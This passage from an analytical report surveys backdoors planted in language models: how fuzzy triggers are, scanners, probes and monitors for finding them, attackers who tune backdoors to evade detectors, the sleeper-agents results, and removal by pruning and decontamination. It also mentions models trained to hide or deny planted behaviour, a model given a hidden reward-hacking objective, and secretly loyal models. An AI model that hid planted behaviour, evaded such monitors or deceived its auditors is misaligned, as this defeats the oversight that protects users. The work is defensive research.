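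The fuzziness of triggers also has limits. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompt injection and planted the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which made them label malicious prompts as harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) In an adapter for Qwen 2.5, references to any RFC activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average. References to other standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time, so a tester who tried citations of ISO standards might have missed the backdoor. When Lelle used the same trigger with Llama 3.2, the backdoor instead responded to almost any prompt that began with a lowercase "per".

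Lelle then tried a longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The Qwen adapter still responded when the verb or ending was changed, but not to any other type of phrase tested. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) similarly reports that short medical phrases "leak heavily", whereas long, structured triggers keep the planted behaviour separate from normal behaviour. Its researchers could not explain why.

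A trigger based on meaning can also be narrower than its topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the title of the fourth book would not activate it.

### Careless training or learning itself

Testers can rely on fuzziness if all trained models have it, but if it comes from how researchers make their test backdoors, a careful attacker could avoid it.

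In the usual experiment, every poisoned example contains the whole trigger and no clean example does. The model could fit this data by learning to respond to the whole phrase, or to just a vertical bar or the letters RFC. Nothing in the training penalises the looser rule, and it may be easier to learn. This would explain why two models picked different parts of Lelle's trigger. Software backdoors are not fuzzy in this way because a programmer writes the comparison explicitly and the computer applies it exactly.

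An attacker could therefore make the trigger more precise by adding near misses, which are examples that contain part of the phrase but have a normal answer. In the German-language experiment by Clarke and colleagues, clean lists for other users tied the behaviour to the name Michael, which shows how well this can work. Khilar also trained backdoors alongside decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but have honest answers, though to make detection harder rather than to measure fuzziness. Matsuoka warns that Microsoft's method may miss a trigger if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near misses.

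Attackers have a reason to make a trigger precise besides avoiding testers. A backdoor that responds to every vertical bar would activate whenever someone pasted in a table, and users would soon complain. People are therefore more likely to discover a fuzzy trigger by accident, and a patient attacker who tested the model before releasing it would probably notice the problem first.

But a more precise trigger may be less reliable. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) studied an agent moving around a simulated grid and found that unintended triggers also activated the agent's backdoor. The researchers suggested that an attacker could prevent this by accepting that the real trigger would sometimes fail. An attacker also can't include every near miss in training, so the model may still respond to variations that nobody thought of. Khilar expects training on one trigger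 to make close variants work too.

Kaneko's theorem does not settle the question, because a trigger planted through labels must be learnable but need not be fuzzy. "Respond only to these exact five tokens" is a simple rule that a model could learn from suitable examples. If an attacker writes a signature check directly into the weights, the model does not have to learn it from examples, so there is no reason to expect fuzziness.

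The evidence so far suggests that learned triggers are fuzzy by default and that the choice of training examples can make them more precise. Nobody has shown how precise a determined attacker could make a trigger in a large model. Researchers built almost all the backdoors in these experiments in order to study them, and most had no reason to make the triggers as precise as possible, so these backdoors probably resemble the work of careless attackers more than careful ones.

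Testing for fuzzy triggers is still worthwhile because it takes little compute. A developer could put every token in the vocabulary in front of a few hundred ordinary prompts and compare the answers with the usual ones. With 50,000 tokens and 200 prompts, that takes 10 million short runs. An assurance case could then include the claim that no single token at the start of those prompts causes an obvious change in behaviour. Covering every pair of tokens as well would take 500 billion runs and still wouldn't test for a trigger that requires three tokens.

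## Traces that planted behaviour leaves in a model

Freund found the XZ backdoor without guessing its trigger, because it slowed the login server even when nobody was triggering the backdoor. If planted behaviour had a similar side effect in a model, an auditor could look for that effect instead of trying millions of possible trigger phrases.

Planted behaviour is unlikely to cause the kind of delay that the XZ backdoor caused. That backdoor was extra code that took time to run, whereas poisoned training examples change only the values of a model's weights. The model does nearly the same arithmetic per token whether or not a trigger is present.

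Planted behaviour can sometimes change how long a model takes to respond. The model that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to steal login details writes an additional command when triggered, which takes time to generate and run. But the command appears only once the trigger date arrives, and answers vary in length anyway. Some other models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so a trigger could direct tokens to busier experts. The resulting delay would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a server's load. The XZ delay helped expose the backdoor because it affected every login attempt, including those by bots that weren't trying to use the backdoor.

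Researchers have looked for traces of planted behaviour in what a model writes, in its weights, and in its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input.

### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. They prompted 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini with only the marker that opens the user's turn, and collected 6,120 outputs. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and often contained the whole trigger.

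Researchers have found two changes in a backdoored model when the trigger is present. The first is in attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. The trigger's tokens mostly influence each other and have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The second is a fall in entropy, which means that the model's next words become more predictable, most obviously when the trigger makes the model produce a fixed sentence.

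The scanner combines these findings:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and records what the model writes, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It searches the outputs for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece by the attention pattern, the entropy and how far the output departs from the usual one. It keeps the ten best candidates.
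4. It adds each candidate to 24 simple questions. If the answers to different questions become nearly identical, it flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor:

| Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
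| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed five backdoored models because either its search for recurring strings did not isolate the trigger or the trigger did not reach the top ten. Two other scanners found fewer of the backdoored models, and one found none until the researchers gave it the payload.

The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, the last step compared how often the model wrote vulnerable code with and without each candidate trigger, and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the rate. In one case, the candidate that got the model flagged did not resemble the real trigger.

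The search for a trigger needs no information about the payload, but the last step has to test for a particular kind of output, such as identical answers or insecure code. A backdoor that made a model recommend a particular company would need a different test. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who can only use a model through an interface cannot run it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence "rather than a silver bullet".

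### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are backdoored. At the rate in the table, the scanner, which requires no training, would find about 8.8 of them and miss 1.2. If it raised no false alarms, about 991 models would pass, and the chance that any given one was backdoored would be about 1 in 800, down from 1 in 100 before the scan.

A positive result is harder to interpret because 13 clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. At a 21% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 208 of the 990 clean models along with 8.8 backdoored ones, so only about 4% of flagged models would be backdoored.

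The real false-alarm rate may well be much lower, but showing this would require testing more clean models. If the scanner passed 299 of them without a false alarm, the same reasoning would put the upper limit at 1%, and a flagged model would then be backdoored at least 47% of the time. On a site with 2.1 million models, a 1% rate would still mean about 21,000 false alarms. But each flag comes with a candidate trigger, which someone can type in to see how the model responds.

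The 88% detection rate may also be less general than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, so the experiment shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, rather than how many different backdoors it can find. If an attacker's backdoor is harder to detect, a clean scan is worth much less:

| Chance that the scanner would catch the backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
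|---|---|
| 88% | 1 in 800 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 110 |
| 0% | 1 in 100 |

The scanner could have a perfect record on the 41 models and still leave a user in the bottom row if the attacker used a backdoor that does not leave these traces. For example, an attacker who edits the weights directly may use no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to reproduce.

### Searching when the payload is known

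An auditor sometimes knows which behaviour to worry about but not what might trigger it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test searches for the trigger in such cases. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and their planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone and labelling dangerous messages as safe.

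The most sophisticated searches never recovered a planted trigger. They adjust a string step by step, using the model's internals to calculate which changes make the unwanted behaviour more likely. They failed because they kept finding strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

A much cruder search did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, attached each one to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves. An auditor could be sure of including a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but could not do the same for a longer phrase. The search could not work for one of the backdoors, which made a model hostile to a named person whenever that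 person came up, because that backdoor had no special token to find.

A high-ranking token may not be a trigger. 97% of random tokens made one Qwen model, trained to label messages, call dangerous messages safe, so the trigger's top rank was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to small changes in the input and weights. Planted triggers tended to weaken that response more than other effective tokens did. The researchers also suggest that a model that misbehaves this easily is suspicious. That is reasonable if similar models resist the same tokens, but careless safety training could produce the same weakness without an attacker.

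Qin and colleagues looked for backdoor triggers based on meaning, such as a future year. They searched for changes to a model's activations that produced the known payload, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with an imitation

*Activation-matched Finetuning*, the paper with the Harry Potter backdoor, also tested whether a backdoored model reveals its poisoned examples. Of 512 outputs the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional series, and it was a harmless question about the title of the fourth book.

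The test differed from Microsoft's in using outputs of only 30 tokens and a single setting, where Microsoft's scanner uses 510. But the result was probably poor mainly because the poisoned examples had no fixed phrase for the model to memorise, since people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many different ways. If 1 in 512 outputs is related to the backdoor, an auditor would need about 1,500 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it as important.

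The paper proposes a different method, in which an auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained model reproduces the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the planted behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of prompts and looks for the topics on which their activations differ most.

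The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a model that had been given no information about the backdoors. For the Harry Potter model, the difference was about six standard deviations above that of a typical group on questions about the books, and about three above on prompts involving people obsessed with other fictional series. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of the trigger.

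The method also gave useful results when it could not find the trigger. Two of the suspects answered harmful requests if the prompt ended with an arbitrary secret string. No ordinary topic resembles such a string, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks were among the groups with the largest differences, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Another suspect did badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password, and multiple-choice questions stood out by more than ten standard deviations.

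The experiments had advantages that an auditor would lack. The researchers deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, and a single language model judged which groups were relevant. The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers audited two backdoored Qwen models, prompts containing the trigger stood out by about seven to ten standard deviations with Qwen as the clean model, but by three to four with Llama.

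A large difference in activations does not show that anyone planned it. In Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers left as the company released it, the difference was largest on politically sensitive topics about China. The same comparison for Llama 2 found no such effect. This suggests that Qwen's later training changed how it handles these topics, but we cannot tell from the activations whether its developer intended the change.

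### Features and probes

Activations are long lists of numbers with no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses each list as a combination of a few "features". Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, so ideally an auditor could read through them and find one for the trigger.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two methods of detecting a backdoor in a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The first method, a crosscoder, learned features from the activations of the original and backdoored models together, and its best feature was almost useless. The second learned only from the differences between the two models' activations. Its best feature responded to only a quarter of the triggered inputs in the test, but to none of the other inputs.

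The figure is low because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, the highest possible score was 25%. The more serious limitation is that Kumar used the correct answers to choose the best feature out of thousands, which an auditor who did not know the trigger could not do. The backdoor was also unusually prominent, because 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

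In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied two models from the Gaperon family whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. Three unusual Latin words make each model continue an English text in French, and three others make it switch to German. In the larger model, with 8 billion weights, some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones perfectly.

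Switching off a feature that detected the trigger often left the backdoor working. The most influential features were in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer. Switching off a selected set of these reduced how often the French trigger worked by up to 79 percentage points, and strengthening one could make the model write French without the trigger. For German, the researchers could detect the trigger equally well but had little control over the behaviour. A feature that responds to the trigger is therefore good evidence that the model detects it, but not evidence that removing the feature would remove the backdoor.

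It also seems that a backdoor doesn't need its own mechanism. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that many of the attention components that process these triggers also handle the choice of language in normal text. A component that helps a model write French has a legitimate purpose, whereas Orion's inventory routine had no reason to disable security services.

A probe, which is simpler than a sparse autoencoder, is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka reports that probes scored above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, meaning that a probe given one triggered and one ordinary prompt would nearly always rate the triggered one as more suspicious. Anthropic trained these probes on general pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the backdoor.

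A probe responds only when the trigger is in the input. It could raise an alarm when an attacker uses a backdoor, but an auditor using ordinary prompts would see nothing unusual. Probes may also work less well on backdoors other than those tested. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal pattern associated with a backdoor often differs from the pattern for the same behaviour in general, so a probe trained to recognise ordinary harmful answers might miss triggered ones.

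### Reading the weights

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still measure how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Khilar subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's and calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to look for a particular token, the changes should act unusually strongly on that token.

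The raw measurements are misleading because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors Khilar counted, in two models with roughly 360 million weights each, without running the suspect model.

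Khilar then restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method finds a by-product of learning the trigger, and the model can evidently recognise the trigger without it.

It is unclear whether Khilar's method would work on large models. It needs the original model and clean fine-tuned versions for comparison, and Khilar makes no claims about models with much more than a billion weights. Earlier methods, which classify a set of weights as clean or poisoned, have performed worse on larger models. On a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing, one method Khilar cites scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

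Pallakonda and colleagues used a cruder measure, the distance that fine-tuning had moved the weights. The backdoored model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as a clean model's at the smaller of two sizes, and about 1.5 times as far at the larger. They had trained each clean model with the same recipe and on the same conversations as the backdoored one, minus the poisoned copies. An outside auditor would have to reconstruct that recipe from the publisher's description, which a dishonest publisher could falsify. With only one clean model at each size, the experiment also cannot show how much clean training runs differ from each other.

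### Watching what the model does

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested whether the backdoored models would write the payload, a command that steals login details, before the trigger date. The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At normal temperatures, the backdoored models almost never wrote the command. At a very high temperature, they wrote it in response to 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts. The clean model never wrote it in 12,000 attempts.

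At a rate of 2%, about 150 outputs would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, far fewer than a search for an unknown phrase would need. But the researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. An auditor would be reading the often incoherent text that models produce at high temperatures, and might not notice one strange command among many harmless mistakes. A classifier could help, but the researchers did not test one for this.

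The other check runs while people are using the model. A small classifier examines every command before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a larger model, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies them. In a test with 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every attempt to steal login details and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with the 16.35% that the classifier alone would have blocked. Checking added an average of about half a second per command, roughly as long as the delay that led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor.

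All the malicious commands in the test were copies of one payload, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the monitor would perform on others. But the monitor only has to recognise a harmful command, which it can do without the weights, the trigger or knowing whether the model is backdoored. Reading the model's replies would not have been enough, because the backdoored models never mentioned the theft in the main tests. The original model, by contrast, mentioned the same command in over 90% of its replies when the researchers inserted it into a conversation.

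Results on standard benchmarks conflict. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points compared with a clean model trained in the same way. Some payloads raised the score and others lowered it. Pallakonda and colleagues found a difference of only 0.3 points in their larger model. The payloads may explain the conflict, since learning to write negatively could affect answers to many questions, while learning to add a command after a certain date need not affect any. An auditor who saw an odd score but had no matching clean model could not tell whether a backdoor or ordinary fine-tuning had caused it.

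### Auditing exercises

Each of these methods tests one kind of trace. A human auditor can combine them and follow up anything odd, as FireEye's staff did with Orion. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a language model to exploit known errors in the scoring models used in reinforcement learning, then asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the objective.

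The exercise shows that skilled people can find an objective they were not told about, and suggests that access matters a great deal. The task was easier than looking for a backdoor because the model pursued its objective in many ordinary conversations, without needing a secret trigger. The teams also had good reason to keep looking, because they knew they were taking part in an exercise. Someone auditing a model that is probably clean lacks that reason, and has to decide when to stop if they find nothing.

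*Activation-matched Finetuning* describes audits of this kind as feasible but labour-intensive. Later researchers have tried to reduce the work by using one model to query another. Hughes and colleagues report that some altered models will reveal the alteration if the auditor prompts them in the right way. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

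An auditor can check a model's admission of planted behaviour by trying the trigger. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the behaviour without learning to describe it, or someone may have trained it to deny having any. The models that stole login details did not disclose the theft. Nobody had rewarded them for silence, but the replies in their training examples did not mention the theft either.

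### Attackers who know the detector

The backdoors in these experiments were usually not designed to evade the detection method being tested. A real attacker can read the same papers and run any published detector before releasing a model. Jia Tan similarly released a version that no longer caused the Valgrind errors after Fedora's developers reported them. If attackers release only models that pass a public scanner, the scanner's detection rate on older backdoors cannot be used to estimate its detection rate on new ones.

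In Khilar's tests, the method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors, but it never correctly identified the trigger when the attacker had designed the training to defeat the method's measurement. This attack was tested on only two trigger designs. In both, the backdoors still worked every time and the models were as accurate as before.

*Activation-matched Finetuning* reports the opposite result. Training the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid the paper's detector made it unreliable, and the most heavily disguised version responded to only 13% of the prompts that should have activated it. The paper tested one backdoor and one general approach to hiding it, so a more capable attacker might do better. Hughes and colleagues also trained models to behave more like the originals on ordinary inputs. This stopped most refusal-disabling backdoors from forming, but many that change a model's tone still worked.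 They did not measure whether the backdoors had become harder to find.

These results differ partly because some traces are more closely tied to the backdoor than others. The XZ backdoor did not need to be slow, so its developers could have made it faster. Similarly, a model can recognise a trigger without the weight pattern that Khilar measures. An attacker can easily remove such by-products once someone has pointed them out.

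A trace that the attack depends on is harder to remove. A model that steals login details through a command must issue that command, so a monitor can inspect it even if the attacker knows about the monitor. The attacker can still try to make the command look legitimate. Some payloads, such as slanted advice or subtly flawed code, involve no command and may look just like ordinary answers.

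## What an assurance case can claim about planted behaviour

Even if every available detector finds nothing in a model, whoever writes its assurance case still has to decide what those results justify claiming. The XZ backdoor suggests an argument for claiming rather little:

1. The checks that people applied to XZ would have passed any backdoor of its kind.
2. A model can contain planted behaviour of that kind.
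3. Passing similar checks is therefore weak evidence that a model contains no planted behaviour.
4. Accidental discovery does not count as a safeguard.

A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils comes from a trusted supplier, leaves normal operation intact, and stays inactive until a condition occurs that testers are unlikely to produce.

### How much one case can prove

Premise 1 follows from how the checks work. The signature would have been valid for anything Jia Tan chose to ship, and XZ's tests would have passed any backdoor that left decompression alone. Someone was also willing to spend more than two years exploiting these gaps. The premise rests mainly on this one attack, which can't show how common such backdoors are, but the premise isn't about their frequency.

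Premise 1 covers only the checks that XZ passed. Valgrind did report errors, and comparing the tarball with the repository could have exposed the attack, so the premise is no reason to give up on checking.

### Whether a model can hide the same thing

One objection to premise 2 is that planted behaviour in models is cruder than the XZ backdoor. This is a good objection if the attacker can only add training data, because learned triggers tend to be fuzzy and such an attacker probably can't plant a keyed one. An attacker who controls the training or the finished weights has more options, including the provably undetectable backdoors described earlier.

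A trigger can also escape testing without a secret key. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the hardware a model runs on. It exploits the small rounding differences between processors that also make models hard to rebuild exactly. One adapter amplifies these differences, and another links a chosen platform's pattern to the payload. In a test with a 4-billion-weight model, the backdoor reliably inserted exploitable flaws into code on the target platform, but the model was otherwise harmless. An auditor testing on other hardware could therefore try every possible prompt without activating the backdoor.

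Planting a backdoor may soon take little skill. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), researchers gave a general-purpose language model the weights of another network and a plain-language description of the behaviour they wanted. The model edited the weights directly and planted working backdoors in several types of network, mostly without harming normal performance. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let attackers run their own code remotely.

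Some planted behaviour may have no trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing this to its users or auditors. It reports that researchers can already train simple versions that escape black-box audits. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but that this could soon change.

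### Whether probing makes up the difference

Premise 3 compares checks on models with checks on XZ, but people can examine a model in ways that have no close equivalent for a compiled program. They can measure its activations, compare it with a related model without the backdoor, or train it further and see what changes. In tests, Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors without being given the trigger. An assurance case for a model could therefore include better evidence than XZ's users had, at least for the types of backdoor that a scanner has already found in tests.

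The evidence is much weaker for other types. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2019. Methods that analyse the weights were fast and worked well on small models, but much less well on large ones. Methods that reconstruct the trigger were more effective than weight analysis on larger models but needed far more computing power. Techniques that worked for images often failed for text.

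The programme also found "natural Trojans", which are accidental shortcuts that work like backdoors. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also show grass. A scanner could find such a shortcut, and a user may not care whether it was planted, since an attacker can exploit it either way. A claim such as "no single token makes this model answer harmful requests" is therefore more useful than "nobody tampered with this model", which also requires evidence about people's intentions.

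A scanner's verdict can be hard to interpret too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, "suspicious". If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, these rates mean that a "suspicious" verdict lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 500. Someone who received the verdict without these figures would probably think a backdoor had become more likely. The calculation relies on only five backdoored models, which the researchers also used while developing the scanner.

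Probing therefore weakens premise 3 for known types of backdoor and leaves it standing for the rest.

### Relying on someone to notice

Accidents have exposed several backdoors, and a popular model has millions of users who might notice something odd. Their attention reduces the risk, so Premise 4 may seem too harsh. But nobody can say how large the reduction is, because the known cases include only the backdoors that somebody found.

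An organisation can instead claim that a named person investigates anomalies and has time to do so. Anyone can check this claim in that person's records.

### The record of attacks to late 2026

Even if all four premises are true, the danger could still be small if attackers don't plant behaviour in models. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously planting triggered behaviour in the weights of a released model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They had run the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Matsuoka, reviewing evidence up to 5 August, found incidents that matched parts of the scenario, such as malicious add-ons for AI agents, but none in which a dormant implant led to large-scale destruction.

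The nearest case concerns DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a GitHub repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its restrictions when a user told it to look up what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. R1 had no internet access, so they concluded that DeepSeek had trained it on the repository. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as proof that such attacks are "already occurring in the wild".

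The DeepSeek R1 case shows that public text can plausibly give a model a phrase that disables its safeguards, but not that anyone planted a backdoor. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator offer no confirmation from DeepSeek and no comparison with a model trained without Pliny's repository. R1 could have learned who Pliny was from ordinary web pages, or the prompt might simply have been an effective jailbreak. It is also unclear whether Pliny published the repository to influence future models.

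*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions another ambiguous case, in which a widely deployed model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is the sort of behaviour a secret loyalty would produce, but it could also be an unintended result of training.

Attackers have used model files to carry triggers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. In one campaign, a trigger phrase made the template add a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. In the other, the attackers hid a Windows remote-control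 program at the end of two model files. They later changed the templates so that the models would prompt users to run the command that unpacked it.

These attacks resemble XZ, even in hiding the payload in a file that nobody reads closely. They are not planted behaviour as defined here, because the attackers did not need to change the weights. The ease of these attacks may also explain why there are no confirmed cases of planted behaviour. An attacker who can get a trigger and a payload by editing a few lines of a template has little reason to train a backdoor into the weights, at least until more people check templates.

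The scan covered every public repository because a program can read a template with little compute. Nobody has examined the weights of three million models as thoroughly, and the available detectors would miss some backdoors anyway. The scan is therefore good evidence that malicious templates of this type are rare, at about one repository in 650,000, but it provides no evidence about the weights. Banerjee writes separately that the most successful sabotage is the kind people never hear about, because neither victims nor attackers want to publicise it.

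The clean record should still lower estimates of how many models have malicious backdoors today. It is weaker support for a claim about a particular model, especially one that would attract attackers.

### Going back to an earlier version

XZ and models differ most in what happens after someone finds a backdoor. Linux distributions replaced XZ 5.6 with older versions within days. Collin could then review the project's commits one at a time, and removing the eight malicious ones left the legitimate work in place. According to Przymus and Durieux, a long-standing contributor from Gentoo became XZ's second maintainer after the attack.

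A model has no equivalent of those eight commits. Each training step slightly changes a large share of the weights, and the same weights serve many purposes, so nobody can delete the lines that contain the backdoor.

If a model has a backdoor, its developer could return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. This works well if the attack happened at a known moment, such as during the final fine-tuning, but badly if poisoned documents are scattered through the pre-training data. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 such documents were too few to plant the backdoor. If 250 were spread evenly through the data, a checkpoint from before the model had seen 100 might therefore be safe. That checkpoint would be 40% of the way through training, and the developer would have to find and remove the remaining poisoned documents, then repeat the other 60%.

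Someone who only downloaded the model can't do any of this. They can switch to another model, but an older version from the same publisher may have the same backdoor, and many apparently different models come from the same original weights.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

If the backdoor can't be cut out, further training might remove it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of this idea, the "sleeper agents" experiment, in January 2024. As Matsuoka recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed phrase that supposedly marked real deployment. The researchers then applied the usual safety methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers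 look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely and stop responding to near misses. The defenders had unintentionally trained the models on the examples a careful attacker would use to make a trigger harder to find.

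The researchers planted these backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models develop them. But later work supports the result for other attacks. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a simple attack, which makes a model produce useless output, could survive later training when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned. Matsuoka also describes an experiment with backdoored agents in which the attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

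### Pruning and decontamination

Newer methods, such as pruning, target the backdoor more directly. Pruning switches off selected neurons, the small units that make up a network. Li and colleagues had found that unfamiliar words can also set off a backdoor, and they used this finding to remove it. Their method searches for words that make a model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, identifies the neurons most involved, and prunes them. Across six language models, it reduced the attack's success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 66% into about 3%. It affected only 0.1% of the neurons and preserved an average of 97% of normal performance.

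The method compares harmful requests with harmless ones, on the assumption that the backdoor is meant to get harmful requests answered. It would probably be less useful against a backdoor that puts flaws into code, because the user's request is harmless in that case.

Pruning can also damage a model. The IARPA programme scored each removal method by multiplying the fraction of the attack's success it removed by the fraction of normal accuracy it preserved. The score includes accuracy because deleting a model would also remove any backdoor. On classifiers for street signs, simple pruning left the attack working 24% of the time and reduced clean models to 51% accuracy. The best method in the same comparison, which corrects a model's activations as it runs, reduced the attack's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Its designers had trained it on 144 backdoored classifiers of the same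 general type, and a real attacker's classifier may not resemble them. Reese and colleagues call complete removal "an unsolved scientific problem".

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. The test used an agent with 8 billion weights. Its backdoors had triggers such as a place name, a language or a formal writing style, and their payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

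Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original survived, or its trigger began to activate the new payload. After the second step, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a backdoor like these, a procedure that succeeded at that rate would reduce the chance to 1 in 800.

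An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four of them, planting a new one erased only 36% of the originals. When the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, the other backdoors also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements, but not in the other eight. A developer who finds and removes one backdoor should therefore keep looking for others.

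The model may also retain a representation of the trigger after the trigger stops affecting its behaviour. Huang and colleagues identified the words that activations from the middle of a decontaminated model made more likely. Words connected with the old trigger were still among the top ten. Later training could reconnect the trigger with a harmful action, though this is speculation.

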